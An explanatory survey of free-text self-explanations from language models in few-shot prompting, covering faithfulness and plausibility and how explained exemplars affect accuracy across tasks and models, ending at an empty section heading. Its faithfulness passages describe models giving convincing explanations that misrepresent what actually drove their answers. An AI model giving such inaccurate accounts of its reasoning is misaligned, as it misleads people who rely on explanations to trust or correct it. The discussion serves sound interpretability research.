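# Free-text explanations from language models in few-shot learning: their reliability and their effect on later learning

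## What explanations are and what makes one reliable

A free-text explanation justifies an answer in ordinary sentences. A language model will write explanations for its own answers, which researchers call self-explanations, if its prompt asks for them or includes a few example answers with explanations. People read them to decide whether to trust an answer, and developers reuse them in new prompts or as training data for other models. Both uses assume that the explanation is reliable, but an explanation can be reliable in one respect and not in another.

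*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) surveys 65 datasets of textual explanations and treats each explanation as an answer to why an input has its label. Some datasets contain highlights, which mark words in the input. Others contain free text or structured explanations, which follow a fixed form such as a chain of facts. One of the survey's examples pairs a sentence about a race dog running on a track with a sentence about the dog running around his yard, and the label is "contradiction". A highlight can mark "track" and "yard", but only free text can add the missing knowledge that people don't usually have a race track in their yard. Unlike a highlighted word, free text can also be false.

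### The few-shot prompt and the order of its parts

A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples, called exemplars, followed by a new question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used as many exemplars as the model could take in at once, typically 10 to 100. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the exemplars as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs, and lists several competing accounts of why models can learn it, including Bayesian inference and a hidden form of gradient descent.

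Here is a short reading question, modelled on a dataset that Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, built so that they would know the right reasoning for every item:

> Olga agrees with Peter. Nadia hangs out with Ruth. Simon hangs out with Victor. Peter is a student. Ruth is a student. Victor is a plumber. Who hangs out with a student?

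The answer is Nadia. As an exemplar, the question can take three forms.

| Format | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Nadia. |
| Explain-then-predict | Ruth is a student and Nadia hangs out with Ruth. The answer is Nadia. |
| Predict-then-explain | Nadia, because Ruth is a student and Nadia hangs out with Ruth. |

When the explanation comes before the answer and proceeds step by step, it is also known as a chain of thought.

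The order of the explanation and answer matters because each word the model produces depends only on the text before it. Write $D$ for the exemplars, $x$ for the new question, $e$ for the explanation and $y$ for the answer. In explain-then-predict, the model produces $e$ from $p(e \mid D, x)$ and then $y$ from $p(y \mid D, x, e)$, so the answer can depend on the explanation. In predict-then-explain, it produces $y$ from $p(y \mid D, x)$ and then $e$ from $p(e \mid D, x, y)$. The answer is already fixed when the explanation begins, at least if the model outputs its most probable word at each step. Ye and Durrett note that the explanations inside the exemplars are part of $D$, so they can shift the answer in either format.

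In explain-then-predict, the explanation can influence the prediction but doesn't have to. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) describes a stricter version, in which one network wrote an explanation and a separate network had to predict the label from that explanation alone. In a few-shot prompt, the model can still see the question when it answers, and it may well predict the answer directly from $x$ without using the explanation.

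### Four properties that can fail separately

Ye and Durrett judge an explanation by its factuality (whether the input supports what it states) and its consistency (whether a human reader would think the answer follows from it). A reader who has the passage can check both. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses two further properties that researchers often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer.

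The question about Nadia shows how each can fail while the others hold. The entries on faithfulness assume what happened inside the model, since we can't determine it from the text alone.

| Explanation and answer | What fails | Why the rest holds |
|---|---|---|
| Victor is a student and Simon hangs out with Victor. The answer is Simon. | Factuality: Victor is a plumber. | Simon follows from the explanation, a reader who skips the passage will accept it, and the model really did process Victor as a student. |
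| Peter is a student and Olga agrees with Peter. The answer is Olga. | Consistency: agreeing with a student is not hanging out with one. | Both statements are true, a hurried reader will nod along, and the model really did match on "student" and ignore the verb. |
| Sentence two relates Nadia to Ruth by the queried predicate; sentence five assigns Ruth the queried class. The answer is Nadia. | Plausibility, for a reader whom the jargon puts off. | The statements are true, Nadia follows from them, and the model really did combine those two sentences. |
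| Ruth is a student and Nadia hangs out with Ruth. The answer is Nadia. | Faithfulness: the model named whoever opens the second sentence, because the answers in its exemplars all stood there. | The statements are true, Nadia follows from them, and readers find them convincing. |

The unfaithful explanation is word for word the good one from the exemplar. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparison with the right answers doesn't help either, because a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation, as Simon's does. Measuring whether users make better decisions has a similar problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and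 random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct outputs, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system works.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing whether or not the model is right. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that it depends on the reader. Medical terminology may persuade a lay person where a doctor sees flawed reasoning. A plausible explanation is worrying when it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasons.

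To test faithfulness, researchers need to define it in terms of something they can observe. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Suppose someone swaps the sentences about Nadia and Simon in the passage. An observer who trusts the explanation expects the answer to stay Nadia, but a model that answers based on position will now answer Simon. The explanation has made the observer's prediction worse, which counts against its faithfulness.

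Tests of this kind assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that language models violate this assumption, since removing a comma can change the output. Inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops several such tests, treats them all as proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommended asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful, because an explanation approximates a much larger computation and some inputs will always expose a gap. This matters because generated explanations can misrepresent the input or hide what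 drove the answer.

### How an explanation can enter learning

Why would anyone expect explanations to make a model better at its task? Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, start from the standard account of training, in which one looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that are most probable given inputs $X$ and labels $Y$:

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

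An explanation can enter at any of the three places on the right.

- As extra input, alongside $X$. The model reads an explanation before it answers, perhaps one that somebody wrote for a similar question. An explained exemplar in a few-shot prompt works this way.
- As a training target, alongside $Y$. Training then rewards the model for producing the explanation as well as the label.
- As a constraint on which model to prefer, through the prior $p(\theta)$. From the explanation about Ruth and Nadia, a developer might derive a penalty on any model whose answer changes with the order of the sentences. This requires someone, or some program, to translate the words into a constraint.

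These roles are not sharply distinct. For example, in the regression $y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_1 x_2$, where $x_2$ is either 0 or 1, the predictions are the same whether we treat $x_2$ as an ordinary input or as information about which model to use. In the second case, the model is a line with slope $\beta_1$ when $x_2 = 0$ and slope $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ when $x_2 = 1$.

Hase and Bansal argue that an explanation, whatever its role, should help for one of two reasons. It may supply information that is neither in the input nor in the model's stored knowledge, or it may specify the task more closely and so indicate which models are good. People explain things to pass on a mental model, and a label alone conveys very little of it. However, a large model's stored knowledge may already include what the explanation contains, or the model may be able to infer it from the input, in which case the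 explanation adds nothing.

To find out when each holds, they built a synthetic task. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers, and its label depends on which of two integers occurs more often. The model isn't told which two to compare. The first number in the sequence, the index, determines two candidate pairs, and the second, the selector, picks one of them. With index 962, for instance, the pairs are (80, 40) and (17, 27), and a selector of 1 means the label is 1 if there are more 80s than 40s. The explanation lists the index and its two pairs. There were 5,000 training sequences and 500 index values, so ten sequences shared each explanation.

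RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, reached about 62% on this task without explanations. When a second model retrieved explanations from the training set and added them to the input, accuracy rose above 98%. Ten times as much training data without explanations gave only 87%. But when the task involved just a few index values, RoBERTa inferred the relevant integers by itself and did as well as if it had been given them. From these and further experiments Hase and Bansal drew six conditions for success:

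1. The model can infer the hidden information better with the explanation than from the input alone.
2. Some easily computed feature links a new input to the relevant explanations. Without the index in the input, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
3. Explanations of some examples bear on the labels of others.
4. The model can interpret the explanation. Surprisingly, giving it only the two integers to count left it at around 75%, where the full list gave over 99%.
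5. The answering model is already reasonably good before the retriever starts to learn.
6. The retriever is already reasonably good before the answering model starts to learn.

Retrieval brought no statistically significant gain on three real datasets with human explanations. Hase and Bansal suspect that at least one condition was not met on these datasets, but they could not tell which.

The last two conditions concern training a retriever, so they don't apply when a person picks the exemplars for a prompt by hand. The others still apply. Hase and Bansal also expected that as models improve, they would need explanations less because they store more knowledge, but could get more out of them because they interpret text better.

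A developer can use a model's explanations for later learning in two ways. The first is to put them in a new few-shot prompt, where they serve as extra input. They change no weights and have no effect once the prompt is gone. The second is to use them as targets for training another model. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. What the student learns from the explanations stays in its weights.

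Either way, somebody has to choose which explanations to keep. The usual rule is a correctness filter, which keeps those that end in the right answer. It would keep "Peter is a student and Nadia hangs out with Peter. The answer is Nadia" because Nadia is the right answer, although she doesn't hang out with Peter. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) labelled mathematical solutions by their final answers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and noted the same weakness, that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right number. It also matters whether the teacher model saw the right answer. An explanation is answer-conditioned if the teacher saw the answer and had to reach it, and answer-blind if it did not see the answer.

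### The datasets

Human explanations can also be answer-conditioned, as in e-SNLI. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Camburu and colleagues showed crowd workers the roughly 570,000 sentence pairs of an existing dataset, SNLI, each with its label. The workers highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote an explanation using them. In one example, the premise has a man leaning over a pickup truck and the hypothesis has a man touching a truck. The explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three.

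The explanations are decent but uneven in quality. Camburu and colleagues found an error rate of 9.62% in a sample of 1,000. The rate was nearly 20% for entailment pairs, where workers often gave only part of the reason. They had already sent 11% of all the explanations back for rewriting because these only repeated the two sentences within a stock phrase. Many of the rest still follow templates, which Wiegreffe and Marasović think is partly natural to the task.

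The explanations also usually reveal the label. A network given only the explanations predicted the label with 96.83% accuracy, so supplying human explanations at test time in effect supplies the answers, a risk that Hase and Bansal warn about. But some explanations fit more than one label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why a woman in the park entails a person in the park and why it contradicts there being no person in the park.

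Three other datasets recur in research on generated explanations:

- HotpotQA: Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, most of which require combining two paragraphs, and marked the sentences that support each answer. In one version of the test, eight irrelevant paragraphs accompany the two relevant ones.
- GSM8K: Cobbe and colleagues collected 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, with solutions that people wrote out in ordinary language.
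- MATH-500: this is a random selection of 500 test problems from MATH, for which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gathered 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a step-by-step solution and a final answer that a program can check.

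## Measuring whether explanations in the prompt raise accuracy

Someone has to write explanations for the exemplars, and the model then produces more text for every question. To test whether the explanations are worth this extra work, researchers can run the same test questions through one prompt with explanations and one without, and compare the accuracy. This comparison measures the combined effect of two changes, because the exemplars now contain worked reasoning and the model, continuing their pattern, writes reasoning of its own. Separating the two effects requires more than two prompts.

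### The comparisons to run

A zero-shot prompt contains no exemplars, only the question and perhaps an instruction. If we include zero-shot prompts, five comparisons are useful.

| Prompts to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Exemplars with bare answers; the same exemplars with explanations before the answers | The whole effect of explain-then-predict |
| Exemplars with bare answers; the same exemplars with explanations after the answers | The effect of predict-then-explain, which can only come from the exemplars' explanations |
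| Zero-shot, answering at once; zero-shot, with an instruction to reason step by step | The effect of the model's own reasoning when it has no example to follow |
| Zero-shot, with an instruction to reason; explained exemplars | What the examples add for a model that would reason anyway |
| Bare exemplars, answering at once; bare exemplars, with an instruction to reason | The effect of the model's own reasoning when the exemplars contain none |

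Papers that seem to disagree about explanations have often run different comparisons from this list. The procedure is the same for all of them:

1. Choose the exemplars once and keep their questions, answers and order the same in every prompt.
2. Repeat the test with several sets of exemplars.
3. Use the same decoding settings throughout, so that the model picks its words in the same way.
4. Make sure that the scoring program recognises right answers equally well under every prompt.
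5. Save the result for each question, not just the totals.

Results vary a lot with the details of a prompt, so a test that uses only one writer's explanations can misjudge how much explanations raise accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had three members of their team write explanations for the same exemplars. In one task, the model had to work out whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each either flipped it or left it alone. Accuracy was 99.6% with one writer's explanations, 71.4% with another's and 50.0% with none.

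The fourth step is easy to get wrong because an answer at the end of a long explanation can take many forms and is harder to find than a bare answer. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, adapted their answer extractor to each model and dataset until few outputs were unreadable. They also tracked where in the output the answer appeared, to check that models told to answer immediately did so.

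### Early results in arithmetic and reading

Wei and colleagues wrote step-by-step explanations for eight arithmetic exemplars. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. The explanation, which comes before the answer, is that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Compared with exemplars that gave only the answer, the explained ones raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, and that of its code-writing model Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%.

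Small models gained little or nothing from explanations in the prompt. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, went from 4.1% to 4.4%, and the smallest version of Google's LaMDA fell from 2.6% to 0.4%. The small models' explanations were fluent but illogical. Even PaLM gained little or nothing on single-step problems, where it already scored 90% or more.

Ye and Durrett ran the comparison on three reading tasks, with 250 test questions for each. The first was the synthetic task, with questions like the one about Nadia. The second used HotpotQA questions, with two misleading paragraphs added to the two relevant ones, and the third was e-SNLI. The prompts held 16, 6 and 32 exemplars respectively, about as many as would fit. The four models were OPT, from Meta, and GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002, from OpenAI. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and text-davinci-002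 was its successor.

Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent for bare answers, explain-then-predict, and predict-then-explain, in that order. The figures are means over five sets of exemplars for InstructGPT and three for the other models.

| Model | Synthetic | HotpotQA (adversarial) | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 29.6 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 52.6 / 43.3 | 44.0 / 39.3 / 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 47.1 / 51.3 | 49.1 / 54.1 / 48.7 | 43.3 / 40.4 / 48.7 |
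| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 58.5 / 53.6 | 53.2 / 58.2 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 41.8 / 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 86.9 / 81.1 | 77.7 / 82.4 / 77.2 | 69.1 / 75.6 / 69.4 |

Explanations cost OPT almost 11 points on the synthetic questions when they came first and made no difference when they came last. InstructGPT shows the effect of order most clearly. On e-SNLI it lost 15 points with explain-then-predict and gained 2.6 with predict-then-explain, although the exemplars contained the same explanations. On the HotpotQA questions, by contrast, explain-then-predict was the best format for all four models. (The paper's prose gives 56.8 and 59.4 as HotpotQA results, but in its table they belong to e-SNLI.)

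Text-davinci-002 was the only model whose accuracy rose on every task with explain-then-predict, including by almost 15 points on the synthetic questions. Ye and Durrett were reluctant to draw scientific conclusions from its results because OpenAI had not said how this model differed from InstructGPT. They also scored how reliable the explanations were (see "Checking explanations against the input and the answer").

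### How much of a gain is noise

InstructGPT's improvement on the synthetic questions, from 54.8% to 58.5%, looks like a modest success. But a different 250 questions would have given somewhat different results. Suppose first that the two accuracies came from separate sets of questions. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so the standard error of the difference is

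$$\sqrt{\frac{0.548 \times 0.452}{250} + \frac{0.585 \times 0.415}{250}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 points. The gain of 3.7 points is smaller than that. A 95% interval around it runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 12.

This calculation throws information away, because both prompts faced the same questions. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help us choose between them. Only the disagreements matter. Suppose, for illustration, that adding explanations turns 30 wrong answers into right ones and 21 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is 9 questions out of 250, or 3.6 points. If explanations made no real difference, each of the 51 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the standard error of the gain would be

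$$\frac{\sqrt{30 + 21}}{250} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points. The paired test is more sensitive, but the gain is still only about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in four. With the same rate of disagreement, it would take roughly 600 questions to put a gain of 3.6 points two standard errors above zero.

Ye and Durrett averaged accuracy over five sets of exemplars, so their figures depend less on the choice of exemplars than a single run would. The standard deviation of accuracy across the sets was 3.1 points with bare answers and 2.1 with explanations. Averaging does not reduce the chance variation from the choice of test questions. The large effects in the table are still unlikely to be due to chance, even by the cruder unpaired calculation, which puts InstructGPT's loss on e-SNLI at more than three standard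 errors and text-davinci-002's gain on the synthetic task at more than four.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems with a zero-shot prompt and with eight explained exemplars. The model failed 92 problems only with the zero-shot prompt, 91 only with the exemplars, and another 91 with both. The total number of failures differs by one, but there are 183 problems that the model solved with one prompt and failed with the other. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is therefore $\sqrt{183}/1319$, about one point, so it's hard to tell a gain of less than two points from no gain, even on the full test set. Cheng and colleagues give no standard deviations, explaining that their models always choose the most probable word and so produce the same output every time. That removes the randomness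 in the output, but the result still depends on which questions happen to be in the test set.

### Why arithmetic gains more than reading

Ye and Durrett noted that their results conflicted with the large gains in arithmetic, and attributed the difference to the tasks. Explanations had helped most on tasks that resemble running a program, while their own tasks required reasoning about a text. Earlier results from Wei and colleagues fit this explanation. Explanations barely raised PaLM's accuracy on CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, and did not raise text-davinci-002's accuracy on CSQA or on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several pieces of everyday knowledge.

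Sprague and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences in 2024. Step-by-step reasoning had raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, mostly with zero-shot prompts.

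| Kind of task | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Harder reasoning in everyday language | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% |

Much of the gain on knowledge questions also came from mathematics. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. The last three kinds of task included 182 pairings of a model with a dataset. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so Sprague and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 182. Only 59 pairings met the stricter threshold, and 26 of those were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

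These tests mainly measure the effect of a model's own reasoning, not of explanations in exemplars. But when Sprague and colleagues added explained exemplars, nearly the same datasets benefited, by similar amounts. Reasoning brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions, like HotpotQA's, require linking several facts. Sprague and colleagues add that even the small average gains outside mathematics and logic may overstate the benefit of explanations, since reasoning uses more computation. They say a fair comparison would let the direct method use as much computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

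To find out why explanations help more in mathematics, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. A model first turned each problem into a formal plan, either a Python program for arithmetic or a set of logical formulas for logic. Then the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan step by step, or an external program ran it. Most of the gain came from working through the plan, and little came from having one. The external program did better still in most settings. So an explanation helps mainly by giving the model a place to keep intermediate results. Commonsense questions have few of these, and although StrategyQA questions take several steps, none of the steps is hard to carry out.

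This account fits most of Ye and Durrett's results but not all. The question about Nadia is easy to write as a logical formula, so it is close to symbolic by Sprague and colleagues' definition, and text-davinci-002 did better on such questions with explanations, as the account predicts. But OPT and GPT-3 did worse on the same questions when they had to explain first. So the kind of task matters, but the model also has to be good enough to write a useful explanation, as the small models' failures in arithmetic suggested.

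### Which part of an explanation does the work

Wei and colleagues varied the exemplars to test whether explanations help only because they add text before the answer or remind the model of relevant facts. In one version, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra computation but no content. In another, the explanation came after the answer. On GSM8K, both versions scored about the same as exemplars with only answers. Writing only the equation helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the story into an equation. The gain seems to come from reasoning in words before the answer.

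Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, divided each explanation into a computation trace (the intermediate results) and the wording that connects those results. They then damaged one or the other in the exemplars and measured accuracy on new problems. Their example is a GSM8K problem in which Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35.

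| Explanation in the exemplars | Example | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The answer is 39. | 7.5% | 26.5% |
| Complete | Originally 32+42=74 chocolates; they still have 74-35=39. | 26.0% | 57.5% |
| Without the intermediate total | 32+42=\_ and \_-35=39 | 21.0% | 29.5% |
| Without the equations | Originally \_ chocolates; they still have \_. | 16.0% | 27.5% |
| With wrong results | 32+42=62 and 62-35=27 | 17.0% | 16.5% |
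| From another exemplar | An explanation of some other problem | 3.0% | 34.5% |
| Equations without wording | 32+42=74, 74-35=39. | 19.5% | 45.5% |

Removing the wording from the explanations lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy by 12 points, and removing the equations lowered it by 30. With wrong arithmetic in the exemplars, the model scored well below its accuracy with bare answers, but with explanations of the wrong problems it scored somewhat above. An irrelevant explanation may still prompt a capable model to reason, whereas the model may copy wrong arithmetic. GPT-3 showed the opposite pattern, so this is far from settled.

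On an easier task, damaging the explanations hardly affected text-davinci-002. The task was to join the last letters of two words, so that "Bill Gates" gives "ls". The model scored 16.0% when the exemplars gave only answers, 100% when they included complete explanations, and 99.5% when the explanations named the wrong letters. GPT-3 fell from 59.0% to 16.0% when the letters were removed from the explanations. Ye and colleagues conclude that models do follow the explanations in their prompts, although a strong model can fill in simple steps itself.

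Accuracy also depends on which exemplars appear together. Models could combine parts of a solution that were shown in different exemplars. Ye and colleagues therefore selected exemplars that resembled the test question but differed from one another. Compared with random selection, this raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 4.0 points on GSM8K, by 3.9 on a set of commonsense questions with explanations, and by 8.5 on e-SNLI. Many of the gains that researchers attribute to explanations are no larger than these. A test that selected exemplars carefully for the prompt with explanations but randomly for the prompt without them could not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the selection.

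### Strong models in mathematics

These results come from models from 2022, which were trained on far less step-by-step reasoning than later ones. Cheng and colleagues returned to mathematics with newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, told the model to reason step by step and mark its final answer with a box. The experiment therefore tested what examples with explanations add for a model that already reasons step by step without them.

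Cheng and colleagues first had to correct a scoring error. Widely used evaluation programs took the last number in the output as the answer to a GSM8K problem. The explained exemplars ended with "The answer is" and a number, a format the programs could score correctly. Zero-shot outputs put the answer in a box, as instructed, and the programs often marked correct answers wrong. When Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring to read the boxed number, zero-shot accuracy rose above that of every prompt with exemplars.

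That first comparison was uneven because only the zero-shot results had the corrected scoring. The conclusion still held when they corrected the scoring throughout and chose eight exemplars by each of seven methods. On both GSM8K and MATH, exemplars with explanations mostly did no better than the zero-shot prompt, and often did worse. A few combinations scored about 0.2 points higher on GSM8K, a difference far smaller than the noise.

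Cheng and colleagues tested what the exemplars contributed under the old scoring by replacing parts of them with "xxx": first the questions, then also the worked solutions, and finally the closing phrase that introduces the answer. Accuracy fell at each stage and returned to the zero-shot level once everything was masked. Exemplars that contained only "So the answer is" and a number still raised accuracy, because they showed the model a layout that the scoring program could read.

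They also damaged the text by replacing half of it with "XXX", shuffling the words, or replacing every word. In most settings this barely affected the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, sometimes did slightly better with half of the text replaced. By contrast, text-davinci-002 lost half its accuracy without the equations. The newer models were stronger, but they were also explicitly instructed to reason, which prompts in 2022 usually didn't do, so the contrast alone doesn't show which difference explains the result.

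Other results suggest that whether explained exemplars help depends at least partly on the model's strength. Under the same instruction and with corrected scoring, they raised the accuracy of weaker models, including Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and the small Llama 3.2 1B. Better explanations made little difference to strong models. Cheng and colleagues tried solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and by Qwen2.5-Max. These generally beat the traditional exemplars but only occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt. The researchers argue that recent models have absorbed so much step-by-step reasoning in training that they ignore the exemplars. They also show that Qwen2.5-7B gives exemplars little attention, a measure of how strongly each new word draws on earlier ones. The masking and noise tests are better evidence, because the attention maps cover single test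 problems and low attention does not necessarily mean no influence.

Strong models still do better in mathematics when they reason before answering, even though demonstrations of how to reason no longer help them. In Sprague and colleagues' zero-shot tests, GPT-4o averaged 36.5% on mathematical questions when it answered at once and 63.3% when it reasoned first.

### Tasks where explaining lowers accuracy

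In some tasks, the model can learn the rule it has to apply only from the exemplars. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, collected nine such datasets, with a total of 8,594 questions. A prompt might show several coloured grids before and after a transformation, or several lists of numbers with the outputs of an unknown function, and then ask for the next output. The exemplars never contained explanations. The model had to either answer immediately or reason first.

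Across 16 models, answering directly was more accurate than reasoning first by an average of 5.10 points, about 30% against 25%. The gap was widest for grids and other symbols, and it grew with more exemplars on the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues could vary their number. Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning helped on symbolic tasks, but in those tasks the model usually knows the procedure and has to carry it out, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' tasks it has to discover the procedure from examples.

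Zheng and colleagues tested two causes. One is that an explanation puts more distance between the exemplars and the answer. To isolate this effect, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation grew longer. When they moved the models' explanations in front of the exemplars, so that nothing stood between the exemplars and the answer, accuracy recovered substantially but remained below that of direct answering. Distance doesn't fully explain the loss, because on two datasets reciting poetry or numbers lowered accuracy less than reasoning did.

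The other cause is that models are bad at putting the rule into words. On two datasets with known rules, Zheng and colleagues tested separately whether models could state the rule and whether they could apply it once they had it, and found that stating it was harder. On one dataset, MiniSCAN, models did both correctly for only 5.32% of the questions but answered 16.65% correctly when they reasoned first, so many right answers must have followed a wrong statement of the rule. Zheng and colleagues infer that the model also picks up the pattern without putting it into words, and that a wrong explanation interferes with this.

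The main comparison excluded models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because they always reason before answering, so they can't be tested without an explanation. In a separate test, such models used about 40 times as much text as ordinary models that answered immediately, and did no better. A developer can still measure how explained exemplars affect such a model's accuracy, but not how the model's own reasoning affects it.

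### Test questions unlike the exemplars

All the comparisons so far used exemplars that resembled the test questions or at least came from a similar task. Explanations might be more useful when the exemplars and test questions differ, because a model that has only seen labels can rely on superficial patterns. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) tested this with eight exemplars, mostly in natural language inference. GPT-4o wrote the explanations after seeing the correct labels, so they were answer-conditioned. "Reusing model-written explanations as examples in a prompt" covers a 2026 comparison of model-written and human-written explanations.

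On ordinary pairs from SNLI, explanations slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, from 90.95% to 90.00%. They raised it on six of eight harder test sets designed to defeat superficial patterns. The largest gain, from 70.67% to 75.58%, was on the first round of ANLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool language models. With explanations, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 4.1 points on SNLI, and it gained on some of the harder sets and lost on others. Most of these differences are between 1 and 5 points, in averages over four draws of up to 500 questions, so the individual figures warrant some caution.

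Honda and Oka then gave the exemplars an explanation for every possible label, including the wrong ones, and had the model explain every label before choosing one. On the first round of ANLI, this brought GPT-4o's accuracy to 77.40%. It also raised accuracy from 63.80% to 70.85% on a hard set of paraphrase questions, where explaining only the right label had not helped. Across five models, the method beat both exemplars with no explanations and exemplars that explained only the right label on at least six of the eight harder sets. On ordinary paraphrase questions, however, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.75% to 78.85%.

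GPT-4o lost about one point of accuracy on language inference when it explained before answering, whereas InstructGPT lost 15 points on the same kind of task three years earlier. Explaining first therefore no longer lowers accuracy much in language inference, at least for GPT-4o, and the reason to use explanations is their benefit on unusual inputs rather than average accuracy.

### Evidence from 2026

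It's usually impossible to know whether an explained exemplar teaches a model something or just brings out what it learned in training. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a 5-billion-parameter model only on text suitable for American elementary schools. For each kind of mathematical question, they gave it three problems with solutions they wrote by hand. Accuracy rose modestly on elementary-school mathematics but did not rise on more advanced mathematics. When they supplied explanations in place of solved problems, neither the model's answers nor its accuracy changed. They caution that a model of this size may learn less from its prompt than the largest models do. Still, their result fits the view that exemplars mainly help a model use what it learned in training.

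A correct explanation doesn't guarantee a useful exemplar either. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in exemplars while keeping every answer correct, and tested models up to Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. For logic puzzles, they added distracting facts and reordered the premises but left the step-by-step explanations unchanged. For word problems, they inserted irrelevant numbers. These exemplars could lower accuracy considerably on unaltered questions, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

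The same happened in a simpler task, judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, with 32 exemplars and 100 random draws. Changing "I can say" to "I can't say" in a favourable review, and its label to "negative", produces a correct exemplar. With enough of these in the prompt, some models judged ordinary reviews less accurately than with no exemplars. A zero-shot baseline would reveal this kind of problem, but a developer who only compared exemplars with and without explanations could miss it, because the same questions would lower accuracy with both prompts.

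## Checking explanations against the input and the answer

Accuracy can be compared without reading the explanations, but finding out whether they are reliable requires checking each one for factuality against the input and for consistency with the answer. The answer also has to be checked separately against the answer key, because a right answer can come with a false explanation and a wrong answer with a true one.

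### Scoring by rule and by hand

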